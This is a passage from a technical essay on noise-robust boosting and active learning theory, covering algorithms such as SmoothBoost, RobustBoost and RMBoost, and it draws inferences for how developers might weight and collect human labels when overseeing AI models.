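The simplest protection is a weight cap, which limits how much training weight one example may receive. Watanabe and Domingo's *MadaBoost* adds such a cap to AdaBoost. Before rescaling, an example's weight can fall below its starting value but can't rise above it. An example that fifty rules in a row have missed therefore weighs no more than one that a single rule has missed. The booster still focuses on mistakes, because the examples it gets right keep losing weight and rescaling shifts their share to the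 rest.

The cap also lets the booster draw fresh examples in every round. An example's weight divided by its starting value is always between zero and one, so the booster can use that ratio as the probability of keeping a newly drawn example. AdaBoost has no obvious way to do this, because its weights have no upper limit.

Watanabe and Domingo point out three weaknesses in their proof. It covers only a version of MadaBoost with gentler updates, it assumes that the rules' edges never increase from one round to the next, and it establishes a much slower speed than AdaBoost's. They also argue that MadaBoost tolerates random label noise because it can work from statistical estimates instead of individual labels. This seems to conflict with Long and Servedio's theorem, which covers MadaBoost, and with the 27 percent error Long and Servedio measured. The results probably differ because a learner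 working from estimates can correct those estimates for the noise, whereas Long and Servedio ran MadaBoost directly on the noisy labels.

Servedio designed SmoothBoost, a booster that caps the weight of each example, to handle malicious noise. In the motivating example, the weak learner tolerates up to 10 percent bad examples, and 1 percent of the data set is bad. If the booster lets single examples reach 20 times the average weight, the bad ones could hold 20 percent of the total weight and the weak learner could fail. A cap of 10 times the average limits their share to at most 10 percent, which the weak learner can tolerate.

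SmoothBoost keeps a running total for each example of how much the rules so far have beaten a target margin. While the total is negative, the example has a weight of 1 before rescaling. Once the total is positive, the weight shrinks as the total grows. Training stops when the average weight falls below a threshold k that the user chose in advance.

The cap follows from this stopping rule. With m examples, the total weight is at least km in every round, and no example contributes more than 1, so no example can hold more than 1/(km) of the total. If a fraction e of the examples are mislabeled, together they hold at most e/k of the total weight. With 5 percent mislabeled and k = 1/4, that is 20 percent.

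The same k also limits the guaranteed accuracy. Any example that the final model gets wrong still has a weight of 1, so when the average weight falls below k, the guarantee is only that the model gets fewer than a fraction k of the examples wrong. The table shows the trade-off when 5 percent of labels are wrong and every rule has an edge of 0.1.

| k | Highest weight, relative to the average | Largest possible share held by wrong labels | Guaranteed training error | Rounds needed, at most |
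|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 times | 20% | below 25% | about 840 |
| 0.10 | 10 times | 50% | below 10% | about 2,100 |
| 0.05 | 20 times | 100% | below 5% | about 4,200 |

In the last row, the cap gives no protection, because a user who wants a training error as low as the rate of wrong labels has to set the cap so high that the wrong labels could in principle hold all the weight. AdaBoost's bound on training error falls to 5 percent after only about 150 rounds.

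Wrong labels can be too much for a weak learner even when they hold only 20 percent of the weight. A rule that contradicts every wrong label then needs an edge above 0.125 on the correctly labeled part to keep any edge over chance on the whole weighted sample. The cap limits this requirement, but the weak learner still has to meet it. On Long and Servedio's four examples, MadaBoost gets stuck because neither base rule has any edge left under the capped weights.

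A cap applies to every example, so it also limits the weight on rare hard cases that are labeled correctly. With k = 1/4, a group that makes up 10 percent of the data can hold at most 40 percent of the weight. A weak learner with an edge of 0.1 may misclassify examples holding up to 40 percent of the weight, so it could get the whole group wrong in every round and still count as a weak learner. SmoothBoost would then stop without having learned the group, while still meeting its guarantee.

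A better algorithm can't remove this trade-off. Servedio proves that no booster with the same accuracy guarantee can have a cap 64 times tighter. The proof uses Michael Kearns and Ming Li's earlier result that, for many problems, no algorithm can learn to an error of ε if malicious examples make up more than ε/(1 + ε) of the data. For a 5 percent error, that limit is just under 4.8 percent.

SmoothBoost is proven to tolerate only far lower rates. For learning a linear rule with a relative margin of 0.1 to within 5 percent error, the proof's conditions allow about one malicious example in 6,400. The constants in such proofs are usually pessimistic, but the proof doesn't justify assuming that a cap makes a few percent of planted labels harmless.

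### Giving up on some examples

Yoav Freund's boosting algorithms go further than capping weights and reduce the weight of examples that the model seems unable to learn. The first, boost-by-majority, sets the number of rounds in advance based on a target error. Toward the end, if so many earlier rounds have misclassified an example that the remaining rounds can't correct it, the algorithm lowers its weight and counts it toward the permitted error.

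Boost-by-majority gives every rule the same vote. *An Adaptive Version of the Boost by Majority Algorithm* (Freund, 2001) introduced BrownBoost, which gives better rules larger votes. BrownBoost treats each round as an infinitesimal step, which leads to the differential equations of Brownian motion. One method of solving them provably takes polynomial time, while another is much faster in practice but has no such proof. BrownBoost becomes AdaBoost when its error goal is zero.

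*A more robust boosting algorithm* (Freund, 2009) also changed the goal. Its algorithm, RobustBoost, is designed to minimize the number of examples whose margin, adjusted for the overall spread of the scores, falls below a target. Each example's weight depends on its margin and on a time variable that runs from 0 to 1. The table applies Freund's weight formula with an error goal of 14 percent and a target margin of zero.

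| Margin | Start (time 0) | Halfway (0.5) | Near the end (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.49 | 0.005 | below 0.0001 |
| −2 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.0005 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.12 | below 0.0001 |

Early on, RobustBoost focuses on mistakes much as AdaBoost does. By the end it gives nearly all its weight to examples close to the boundary and ignores those far away on either side. No convex potential can produce such weights, so Long and Servedio's theorem doesn't apply.

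Freund tested RobustBoost on their data with 21 yes-or-no features, using ten sets of 800 examples and flipping 10 percent of the labels.

| Training error | AdaBoost | LogitBoost | RobustBoost, target margin 0 | RobustBoost, target margin 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the noisy labels | 28.1% | 26.6% | 13.2% | 10.0% |
| Against the correct labels | 24.3% | 22.6% | 5.5% | 0.9% |

After 100 rounds, RobustBoost gave almost no weight to the large-margin examples, whether their labels were right or wrong. The mislabeled copies of those examples mislead the convex boosters. On a second problem, with decision stumps and 20 percent noise, the error against the correct labels was 15.6 percent for AdaBoost, 11.2 percent for LogitBoost and 6.5 percent for RobustBoost. Both problems were synthetic, and Freund calls for tests on real data.

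The user has to supply an error goal. Freund suggests searching for the lowest goal at which the algorithm finishes in a reasonable number of rounds. He used 14 or 15 percent for data with 10 percent noise. A non-convex potential is also harder to minimize, so the algorithm may not find the best available model.

For hard cases, the bigger drawback is that RobustBoost can fail to learn correct labels, because it in effect ignores a label that the model strongly disagrees with. Suppose 3 percent of a training set consists of code with a subtle security hole, and the model confidently classifies all of it as safe. Late in training, the correct labels on this code have almost no weight. RobustBoost can then meet an error goal of 14 percent and finish without learning any of them.

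### Branching programs

The branching-program booster that Kalai and Servedio analyze starts with a single leaf holding all the examples. At each step it reweights the examples in a leaf so that the positive and negative ones have equal total weight, then uses the weak learner to find a rule that splits the leaf in two.

The balancing forces the weak learner to distinguish positive examples from negative ones. If 80 percent of the examples in a leaf are positive, a rule that labels every example positive has an edge of 0.3, but it has no edge once the examples are balanced.

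The booster measures a leaf's uncertainty as 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of the leaf's examples that are truly positive. The uncertainty is 1 when the classes are evenly split and 0 when only one is present. A rule with edge γ on the balanced examples multiplies the uncertainty by at most 1 − 2γ². The booster merges leaves with similar values of p because the number of leaves could otherwise grow exponentially.

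In this scheme, an example's label has only a small effect on its weight. The path to a leaf depends on the example's features, so a mislabeled email ends up in the same leaf as correctly labeled copies of it, however many rules have contradicted its label. The label affects the weight only when the booster balances the leaf. If 30 percent of a leaf is positive, each positive example counts about 2.3 times as much as each negative one. That factor depends on the current leaf and doesn't compound over rounds.

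Balancing makes the noise worse within a leaf because the correctly labeled majority loses weight, so a larger share of the remaining weight falls on wrong labels. If labels flip with probability e and the rarer class makes up a fraction p of the leaf, the noise rate after balancing is e(1 − p)/(p + e − 2pe). With 10 percent noise, it rises to 21 percent when p is 30 percent, 39 percent when p is 15 percent, and 50 percent when p is 10 percent. At 50 percent the labels contain no information, so the booster stops splitting a leaf once its rarer class is about as rare as the labeling errors. Predicting the majority class in such a leaf is wrong about a fraction e of the time, so the whole program's error gets close to e but not below it.

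### The limit of 1 − e

Kalai and Servedio prove that this limit also applies to boosters that don't use branching programs. Under random noise at rate e, no efficient black-box booster can guarantee an accuracy above 1 − e. A black-box booster can run the weak learner on any examples but can't inspect how it works, and all the standard boosters are of this kind. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography rests on the same assumption.

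The difficulty is clearest when failures are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 model outputs are harmful and 10 percent of labels flip at random. On average, 45 harmful outputs and 95 harmless ones get the label "harmful". Even if the booster discards everything labeled "harmless", only 32 percent of what remains is truly harmful. It cannot assemble a sample that is half harmful, so the weak learner can keep answering "harmless" to everything, which is correct for 95 percent of the 1,000 outputs.

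To turn this into a proof, Kalai and Servedio construct a weak learner that is as unhelpful as the definition allows. It returns the true function only when nearly half of its sample consists of different, truly positive examples. Otherwise, it memorizes the majority label of any example that appears many times in its sample and answers "negative" to everything else. The true function looks random to any efficient algorithm, so the booster can't learn it on its own.

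The limit applies to what a booster can guarantee for every weak learner, and some weak learners may allow much better results. Kalai and Servedio also show that a slightly stronger requirement on the weak learner removes the limit. If the learner always returns a rule whose answers vary with the truth, which excludes constant answers, their booster can reach any accuracy despite random noise.

### Losses that cancel random noise

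Another way to limit the effect of wrong labels is to choose a loss under which random errors cancel out. The simplest example is the unhinged loss, 1 − margin, and another is the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(margin)). For both, the losses at any margin and its opposite add up to a constant, which is 1 for the sigmoid. If 10 percent of labels flip, the expected sigmoid loss is therefore 0.8 times the clean loss plus 0.1, so the same model minimizes both. Under the logistic loss, the sum grows with the size of the margin, so noise penalizes confident predictions.

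Mazuelas and Álvarez (2025), in *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees*, note that the theory behind such losses mostly assumes uniform noise and unlimited data. Long and Servedio later made the more serious criticism that the unhinged loss can leave a model no better than chance even with clean labels.

Experiments on the quadratic loss, (1 − margin)², which also tolerates uniform noise in theory, suggest that this concern also arises in practice. Mazuelas and Álvarez ran the boosting package XGBoost with this loss on standard data sets. On a credit data set, the quadratic version's error was 22 percent with clean labels and 24 percent with 10 percent noise, while AdaBoost's rose from 14 to 18 percent. On a diabetes data set, the quadratic version's error stayed at 34 percent, while AdaBoost's rose from 27 to 31 percent. Noise changed the quadratic version's error less in both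 cases, but AdaBoost was still more accurate on the noisy data.

### Bounded noise and the agnostic setting

For bounded noise, Diakonikolas and colleagues built an efficient booster whose error approaches the upper limit on the probability that a label is flipped, and proved that efficient black-box boosters can't do better in general. That limit has to cover the noisiest cases, so if reviewers mislabel most prompts 2 percent of the time but a small, difficult group 40 percent of the time, the booster only guarantees an error of at most about 40 percent on the whole data set.

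In the agnostic setting, the definition of a weak learner has to change. On some weightings of the examples, there may be no rule much better than chance, so it is unreasonable to require a fixed edge on all of them. Da Cunha and colleagues instead use a rule's correlation with the labels, which is one minus twice its error. Their weak learner must return a rule whose correlation is at least γ times that of the best rule in a reference class, minus a small allowance ε₀.

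For example, let γ be 0.2 and ε₀ be 0.05. If the best rule has an error of 12 percent, its correlation is 0.76, so the weak learner must reach a correlation of 0.102, which is an error of about 45 percent. If the booster shifts weight toward wrong labels until the best rule's error is 37.5 percent, the required correlation falls to zero and random guessing is enough, even though the best rule's error is still well below the 50 percent expected from chance.

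Da Cunha and colleagues avoid this problem with a brute-force algorithm that tries every possible relabeling of the training set and runs a version of AdaBoost on each. One relabeling matches the best rule's answers exactly. Ordinary boosting works on that relabeled set because it has no noise relative to the best rule. The algorithm then filters the resulting models by their margins and picks the one that performs best on separate validation data.

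This method uses close to the minimum number of examples, but its running time is exponential in that number, and 30 examples already have about a billion relabelings. *Sample-Near-Optimal Agnostic Boosting with Improved Running Time* (da Cunha, Høgsgaard and Paudice, 2026) reduced the running time to polynomial in the number of examples when the other parameters are fixed. With n training examples and a weak learner that needs m₀ examples per call, the new algorithm makes on the order of n^(m₀ + 3) calls. If m₀ is only 10 and n is 1,000, that is 10³⁹ calls, so the advance is mainly theoretical.

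Faster agnostic boosters exist, but they need more data. According to the 2026 paper, the number of examples grows with 1/(γε)² for the near-optimal methods, where ε is the permitted excess error. For earlier efficient methods, it grows with the third or fourth power of 1/(γε). At γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, ignoring other factors, the second power gives 40,000 examples and the third gives 8 million. Some of these efficient methods, in a line of work that Adam Kalai and Varun Kanade began in 2009, change labels from round to round but keep the frequency of each input the same, so no case gains weight.

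### RMBoost

RMBoost, the robust minimax booster of Mazuelas and Álvarez, limits the scores instead of the weights. It considers every distribution of examples on which the base rules' average agreement with the labels is close to its value in the training set. It then searches all classifiers for the one with the lowest worst-case error over these distributions.

RMBoost's problem simplifies to maximizing the average margin, minus a penalty λ on the total size of the votes, while keeping every score between −½ and ½. The unhinged loss also rewards the average margin, but RMBoost's bounds mean that an easy example adds nothing more once its score reaches ½. The bounds also limit the damage from wrong labels, because flipping one label among n changes the average margin by at most 1/n.

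The error guarantee compares RMBoost with an ideal version trained on unlimited clean data. Wrong labels add at most 2P times the distance between the two sets of votes, where P is the overall probability of a wrong label. This holds for any pattern of label errors, including one an adversary chose, but the distance can be large. If P is 5 percent, a distance of 2 adds up to 20 percentage points of error, and a distance of 10 adds up to 100, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. For uniform random noise, a second bound has no such term, and enough data removes the effect of the noise.

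Matching the clean result is useful only if the clean result is good, and on Long and Servedio's four examples it isn't. With γ = 0.05 and unlimited data, so that λ can be zero, RMBoost's best votes are α₁ = 0.5 and α₂ = 1.9. The large-margin point and the puller get scores of 0.5, but both penalizers get −0.07, so RMBoost misclassifies half of the examples. Random noise doesn't change these votes. Setting α₂ to zero would classify all four examples correctly.

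RMBoost does not choose that solution because it minimizes the error of a classifier that answers at random, with probabilities set by the scores. By that measure, the votes it chooses have an error of 28.5 percent, compared with 35.6 percent for the votes that get every sign right. A second guarantee compares RMBoost with the best possible classifier, but its error term is small only when combinations of base rules can approximate that classifier, and combinations of two fixed coordinates cannot approximate it.

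The results on real data are better. Mazuelas and Álvarez report test errors on eight data sets, both with clean training labels and with 10 percent of the labels flipped at random. The table gives averages over the eight data sets.

| Method | Clean labels | 10% noise | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 18.3% | 22.3% | 3.9 points |
| LogitBoost | 18.7% | 21.9% | 3.2 points |
| XGBoost, quadratic loss | 21.4% | 23.3% | 1.8 points |
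| RMBoost | 17.9% | 19.7% | 1.8 points |

With noise, RMBoost had the lowest error or tied for it on seven of the eight data sets. The standard deviations on single data sets are mostly between 2 and 5 points, so the overall pattern is more convincing than any one comparison. In a harsher test on the credit data, Mazuelas and Álvarez flipped the labels with the largest margins. AdaBoost's error rose quickly, while RMBoost's rose only mildly.

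RMBoost also estimates its own error from the training data. With noisy labels, the estimate was too high on all eight data sets, by 1 to 6 points. The algorithm's main drawback is computing time, because it solves a linear optimization problem in every round and scales poorly to large training sets.

### Rules for oversight

None of these guarantees covers a large neural network or a human reviewer, so every rule in this part is an inference from the boosting results.

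Weight caps in boosting suggest limiting how much more any hard case can count in training than an average one. A developer who expects 5 percent of labels to be wrong, and whose training procedure can tolerate 20 percent, could allow a case up to four times the average weight. The cap should apply to training weight and not to reviewers' time, since an extra hour of checking a label doesn't amplify an error in it. The number of cases from any one source also needs a limit, because a contractor who plants 50 similar prompts gets 50 times the influence that the cap allows for one.

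A developer might conclude from BrownBoost and RobustBoost that it is better to stop training on cases whose labels the model keeps contradicting. Dropping these cases from oversight altogether would be reckless, because they include the ones where the model is confidently wrong. The developer should remove them from the training set and send them to a second reviewer.

Branching programs suggest choosing where to focus by type of case. If a model does badly on questions about drug interactions, the developer would collect more labels across that whole topic instead of adding weight to the individual questions where the model's answer differs from the label. The many correct labels on similar questions would then outweigh a single wrong one.

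The 1 − e limit matters most when failures are rarer than labeling errors, as with the 50 harmful outputs among 1,000. An overseer can ask for a second label, which helps here. Suppose a second reviewer, who also errs 10 percent of the time, checks the 140 outputs labeled "harmful". On average the reviewer confirms about 40 of the 45 harmful outputs and 10 of the 95 harmless ones, so about 81 percent of the confirmed set is truly harmful. This works only if the two reviewers err independently.

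RMBoost suggests limiting the range of a reward model's scores, so that obvious preference pairs stop influencing training once the model ranks them clearly. Judging by the four examples, this can still leave subtle pairs in the wrong order, so the developer would have to measure accuracy on those pairs separately.

Work on agnostic boosting suggests training several models under different assumptions about which labels are wrong, then choosing among them on validation data. Da Cunha and colleagues validate on labels from the same source as the training labels. A developer worried about persistent errors would need validation labels from a more careful source. Otherwise, the comparison would favor the model that best reproduces those errors.

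## The view that focusing saves labels even when they are noisy

The boosting results concern labels that a developer already has. In active learning, the cases start out unlabeled, and an algorithm chooses which ones an overseer should label. The aim is to reach a given accuracy with fewer labels than random sampling needs. Much of the theory supports focusing on hard cases even when labels are noisy. A hard case here is one on which the candidate rules still disagree, usually because it lies close to the decision boundary.

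### Choosing a case before its label exists

*Minimax Bounds for Active Learning* (Castro and Nowak, 2008) lets the choice of each case depend on all the earlier cases and their labels, but not on the label the algorithm is about to receive. So, unlike in AdaBoost, a wrong label can't be the reason the algorithm first focuses on a case, and an active learner would probably never request a label for a trivial prompt.

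Wrong labels can still hurt an active learner, because each label influences which examples it chooses later. Castro and Nowak note that practical active learners often do very well with a few labels and then fall behind random sampling as labels accumulate. They take this as a sign that the first few labels sidetracked the learner.

### Finding a cut-off

The textbook example is a rule with a single cut-off. Suppose each of a model's answers has a risk score, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and reviewers judge an answer harmful exactly when its score is above an unknown cut-off. A developer wants to find the cut-off to within 0.001.

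If the developer chooses answers at random, they know only that the cut-off lies between the highest score labeled harmless and the lowest score labeled harmful. After n labels, the nearest labeled score on either side is about 1/n away on average, so locating the cut-off to within about 1/1,000 takes roughly 1,000 labels. In a binary search, the developer first requests a label for an answer with a score of 0.5, and each label halves the remaining interval. After ten labels, the interval is 1/1,024 wide.

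If 20 percent of labels are wrong and the developer asks each of the ten questions once, all ten answers are correct only 11 percent of the time. If the noise is independent each time a question is asked, the developer can repeat every question and take the majority answer. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, guarantees that with 26 repeats each majority has less than a 1 percent chance of being wrong, though an exact calculation shows that 13 are enough. Ten questions with 26 repeats take 260 labels and give at least a 90 percent chance that every majority is right. Random sampling would need more than its original 1,000 labels, since its labels are noisy too.

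*Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning* (Castro and Nowak, 2006) describes a method that needs fewer labels, probabilistic bisection, which keeps a probability distribution over the possible cut-offs. Suppose the first reply, at 0.5, is "harmful", which suggests a lower cut-off. With 20 percent noise, the method multiplies the probability density below 0.5 by 1.6 and the density above it by 0.4. The lower half now holds 80 percent of the probability, and the next question is at the new median, 0.3125. No single reply rules out half of the range, so later replies can correct an early mistake. For a version by Burnashev and Zigangirov, the average error after n labels at this noise level is at most 2 × 0.9^(n/2), which falls below 0.001 at 145 labels.

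Repeating a question doesn't correct an error that the panel makes every time. Suppose the true cut-off is 0.3, but the panel always judges the answer at 0.5 harmless. Asking 26 times gives the same wrong label each time, so the search moves to the upper half. Every later label is correct and moves the search back down toward 0.5, so it ends just above 0.5. Because the panel misjudged one answer, the developer wrongly accepts every answer with a score between 0.3 and 0.5, a fifth of the total.

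Nine replies in a row pointing the same way should arouse suspicion, but a plain binary search doesn't check for them. The developer could also ask about 26 different answers with scores near 0.5. That works if the panel's error is limited to one answer, but not if the panel makes the same error on neighboring answers, as one that approves every invented citation would. Castro and Nowak assume that labels are independent given the cases, even when the learner asks about the same case twice. So the savings plausibly carry over to oversight where the errors are misclicks and lapses of attention, but that is an inference, and it doesn't extend to mistakes that a whole panel shares.

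### Searching where the rules disagree

The cut-off example assumes that the best rule disagrees with a label only when the label is wrong. *Agnostic Active Learning*, by Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford, drops that assumption and introduces an algorithm called A².

Without noise, one label eliminates every rule that contradicts it. In the agnostic setting, even the best rule contradicts some labels, and a rule that does badly on the queried cases may still be the best overall. Suppose 10 percent of cases are hard. Rule A errs on 30 percent of the hard cases and 1 percent of the rest, which is 3.9 percent of all cases. Rule B errs on 20 percent of the hard cases and 5 percent of the rest, which is 6.5 percent of all cases. A developer who labels only hard cases will pick B, even though A makes fewer errors overall.

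A² avoids this mistake by letting the rules define the region it searches:

1. It starts with every rule in the class.
2. It samples cases at random from the region where the surviving rules disagree, and requests their labels.
3. It calculates a range of plausible error rates for each rule.
4. It drops a rule only if the lowest plausible error of that rule is above the highest plausible error of some other rule.
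5. It repeats these steps on the smaller region where the remaining rules disagree.

Labels on cases where the surviving rules all agree can't help the developer choose among them. If two rules disagree on 10 percent of cases, 400 labels from those cases let the developer estimate each rule's error on them to within about 5 percentage points, which is half a point over the whole data set. A random sample would need about 4,000 labels to include 400 such cases.

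A² never converges significantly more slowly than ordinary learning from random samples, as Hanneke (2011) notes in *Rates of convergence in active learning*. Its advantage depends on how quickly the region shrinks. The disagreement coefficient, which Hanneke introduced, compares the size of the region with how far its rules are from the best one. Cut-offs within 0.01 of the best one disagree only on an interval of width 0.02, so the coefficient is 2.

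The coefficient can be far larger. Suppose the best rule flags nothing, and the class also contains 100 rules that each flag one of 100 equally common topics. Each of these rules differs from the best rule on only 1 percent of cases, but for every case one of them disagrees with the best rule, so the coefficient is 100. A developer looking for the one unknown topic on which a model fails is in a similar position. This is only an inference from the example, but a search for rare, unrelated failures may gain little from this kind of focus.

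*Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2025) proves a limit of this kind for linear rules. When the features follow a bell curve, a learner that picks from a pool of m unlabeled cases needs on the order of d/(ε log m) labels, where d is the number of features and ε is the target error. It therefore can't do substantially better than random sampling. This is because a linear rule can cut off a small corner of the data, and the learner has to find that corner before it can choose cases near the boundary.

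### When labels are close to a coin toss

Matti Kääriäinen showed in 2006 that no choice of cases can get around certain kinds of noise. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, illustrate the argument with a data set that contains a single case. Suppose reviewers call it harmful either 51 or 49 percent of the time, and the learner has to find out which. The learner has no other cases to choose from, and needs about 6,800 labels to be right 95 percent of the time. The number of labels grows with 1/ε², where ε is the distance from an even split, which is the same rate as for random sampling.

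*Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) adapts the argument to decision stumps, which boosters commonly use. It shows that an active learner needs on the order of 1/ε² labels to find a stump whose error is at most 1 + ε times that of the best stump.

Kääriäinen found the same limit for labels with no randomness, provided the true rule lies outside the learner's class. If two rules disagree on a very large set of cases, and the fixed labels favor one rule in 51 percent of them, each newly labeled case is like another toss of a slightly biased coin. Persistent errors scattered over many cases create this situation, so even labeling new cases helps only slowly.

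If the two rules disagree on just 500 distinct cases, the learner can label each one once and find out which rule is better. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) leaves active learning with fixed labels to future work but suggests it may have a significant advantage over random sampling.

Bounded noise is much less of an obstacle. In Kääriäinen's analysis, if the best possible rule is in the class, learning takes essentially as many labels as it would without noise, so the cut-off search still needs only a logarithmic number. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) cautions that savings this large typically occur only with relatively simple classes and favorable noise.

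Castro and Nowak studied the cases between these extremes, where labels become less reliable toward the boundary and either label is equally likely at the boundary itself. They think the probability of each label most likely changes linearly near the boundary in practice, because small measurement errors in the features smooth out any sudden jump. If a learner then misplaces the boundary by a small distance t, the extra error is only proportional to t², because the cases it misjudges were almost equally likely to have either label.

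The table uses their rates to compare how many labels are needed for an extra error of 1 percent, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The parameter κ describes how flat the label probabilities are near the boundary.

| Label probabilities near the boundary | Chosen cases | Random cases |
|---|---|---|
| Change linearly (κ = 2) | 100 | 1,000 |
| Flatter (κ = 3) | 460 | 2,150 |
| Very flat (κ = 10) | 4,000 | 6,300 |
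| Limit as κ grows | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The advantage also shrinks as the number of features rises. With ten features, a fairly rough boundary and κ = 2, halving the error takes about 45 times as many labels for an active learner and 64 times as many for random sampling.

Castro and Nowak get these rates for a single cut-off by keeping most questions away from the point of greatest uncertainty. Their method asks only about points on a grid whose spacing depends on how fast the labels become reliable. If no grid point is too close to the cut-off, every label carries some information. The cut-off's location is unknown, so the method divides the budget among three shifted grids, at most one of which can have a point very close to the cut-off.

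### Cases with no better answer

Some cases may have no better answer, such as a joke on which reviewers would always split evenly. Kpotufe, Yuan and Zhao (2022) show in *Nuances in Margin Conditions Determine Gains in Active Learning* that such ties can remove the advantage of choosing which cases to label.

Theorists had used two versions of a noise condition almost interchangeably. Both limit how many cases have nearly even labels, but one puts no limit on exact ties. Exempting ties is sensible because either answer to a tied case has the same error rate. The exemption doesn't change the rate for random sampling, but if ties are allowed and the data are spread fairly evenly, no active learner can beat that rate by more than a constant factor.

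For example, with two features and one typical setting of the noise and smoothness parameters, an active learner's error falls as n^(−2/3) when the condition excludes ties and as n^(−1/2) when it allows them. Ignoring constants, reaching 1 percent error takes 1,000 labels when ties are excluded and 10,000 when they are allowed. An active learner saves labels by no longer requesting them in regions where the answer is clear. It should stop requesting them in tied regions too, but it needs many labels to distinguish a tie from a slight majority.

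An active learner can still gain when the data are spread unevenly, because it can sample the whole boundary, while a random sample might miss parts of it. The theorem is also limited to very flexible rules, restricted mainly by smoothness, and Kpotufe and colleagues leave open whether ties matter as much for simpler classes of rules.

### A saving for every class

Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, answered a question that had been open for about two decades. The paper proved that, for classes of limited complexity in the agnostic setting, the leading term in the number of labels needed is always smaller for the best active learner than for random sampling, by a factor proportional to the error of the best rule in the class. Hanneke (2012), in *Activized Learning*, had already proved that active learning has an asymptotic advantage when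 labels contain no noise.

Suppose the best rule disagrees with 10 percent of the recorded labels, and the developer wants a rule whose error rate is within 1 percentage point of that. Ignoring constants, the leading term for random sampling is 0.1/0.01², or 1,000 labels, per unit of the class's complexity. For active learning, this term is multiplied by the best rule's error rate of 0.1, which gives 100 labels.

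Comparing two rules shows where the factor comes from. If each has an error of 10 percent, they can disagree on at most 20 percent of cases, because one of them must be wrong wherever they differ. At least four out of five random labels therefore can't help to choose between them. But with many rules, the regions of disagreement can together cover every case, as in the example with 100 topics. Earlier guarantees, including those for A², multiplied the leading term by the disagreement coefficient or something like it, which could cancel the saving. The guarantee for Hanneke's new algorithm doesn't have that multiplier in its leading term.

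On this view, focusing saves labels by isolating the regions where error estimates vary most. *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) applies a similar strategy to random samples. Its algorithm looks for pairs of surviving rules that have nearly equal errors but disagree on many cases. It sets those cases apart, handles regions with different noise levels separately, and gradually discards poor rules.

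"Always better" refers to the leading term and is compatible with the earlier limits. When the best rule errs almost half the time, the factor is close to one half and Kääriäinen's 1/ε² growth remains. When the best rule's error stays at 10 percent, the saving stays at about tenfold however small the target becomes, whereas in the cut-off example it keeps growing.

The remaining terms can matter when the best rule is very accurate. If its error is 2 percent and the target is still 1 percent, the leading terms are 200 for random sampling and 4 for active learning. For general linear rules, the limit proved by Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma adds a term on the order of 1/ε, or 100, for each feature, ignoring logarithmic factors, which could remove most of the apparent fiftyfold saving.

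### Noise-seeking and abstention

An algorithm that looks for uncertainty can request too many labels where the two answers are almost equally likely. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (Zhu and Nowak, 2022) calls this noise-seeking. Suppose half of a model's prompts ask for jokes on which reviewers split evenly, and a few ask about drug doses on which reviewers would agree. A learner that requests a label whenever it can't rule out an even split may use most of its labels on the jokes, where its answer makes no difference to the error rate.

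Zhu and Nowak prove that for any labeling budget B above a certain minimum, there is a problem on which every learner of this type has an average extra error at least on the order of 1/B. With the same budget, their own algorithm reaches a much smaller error chosen in advance.

Their algorithm may abstain, at a price slightly below the 0.5 that a random guess would cost on average. It keeps every candidate function that fits the labels so far almost as well as the best one, then looks at the range of probabilities these functions give for a new case. With a price of 0.4, the rules work as follows:

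- A range of 45 to 55 percent lies entirely between 40 and 60, so the algorithm abstains and requests no label.
- A range of 65 to 90 percent lies entirely above 50, so the answer is already clear and a label is unnecessary.
- A range of 30 to 70 percent could still conceal a clear answer on either side, so the algorithm requests a label.

Abstention also avoids the problem in Kääriäinen's example. If the best rule for the single case errs 49.5 percent of the time and abstaining counts as 0.49 of an error, abstaining has a lower expected loss than following that rule, and the learner needs no labels to abstain. For cut-off rules, Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy use abstention to reduce the growth in the number of labels needed from 1/ε² to the square of log(1/ε), whatever the noise.

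The label saving depends heavily on the penalty for abstaining. The bounds in both papers contain a factor of 1/γ², where γ is the gap between the penalty and 0.5. At a penalty of 0.49, that factor alone is 10,000, which equals 1/ε² for a target ε of 1 percent, so the guarantee beats random sampling only for targets much smaller than 1 percent. A penalty of 0.4 reduces the factor to 100, but the learner may then abstain on cases where reviewers lean 60 to 40.

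Zhu and Nowak's algorithm abstains only on cases whose true label probabilities are close to even, so it won't send obvious cases to an expert. Their guarantee requires one of the candidate functions to match the true label probabilities, or to come within the target error of them. This is hard to check for a large network. The algorithm also doesn't treat a persistent error as noise. If a panel approves every invented citation, the estimated probability of approval approaches 100 percent, and the algorithm stops requesting labels for them.

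In oversight, abstaining could mean passing a case to a more careful overseer. This is an inference from the theory, but it suggests that developers should distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. More labels of the same kind help when the model hasn't yet learned an answer that reviewers would agree on, but when reviewers are split, the developer needs better guidelines or a better judge.

### Picking the most uncertain cases

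None of the guarantees above covers uncertainty sampling, the simplest form of active learning. It trains one model and requests labels for the cases whose predicted probabilities are closest to one half. Mallen and Belrose's method of buying high-quality labels for the least certain examples is a form of uncertainty sampling.

Each guarantee depends on something that uncertainty sampling lacks. A² samples at random within its region and compares many rules, and it discards a rule only on strong evidence. Probabilistic bisection uses a limit on the noise rate to decide how much weight to give each reply, and Castro and Nowak's grids avoid the most uncertain points. Hanneke's saving requires the new algorithm, and Zhu and Nowak's requires a step that recognizes ties. A single model's uncertainty can't replace these safeguards, because an early wrong label may leave the model confident where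 it shouldn't be, and it will then request no labels there.

An implementation of one of the designed algorithms may not keep its guarantee either. The confidence ranges in the proofs are very wide, and *Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification* reports that many practical versions replace them with an adjustable constant. That constant is hard to set before seeing a lot of data. If it is too small, the algorithm can discard the best rule after a few unlucky labels.

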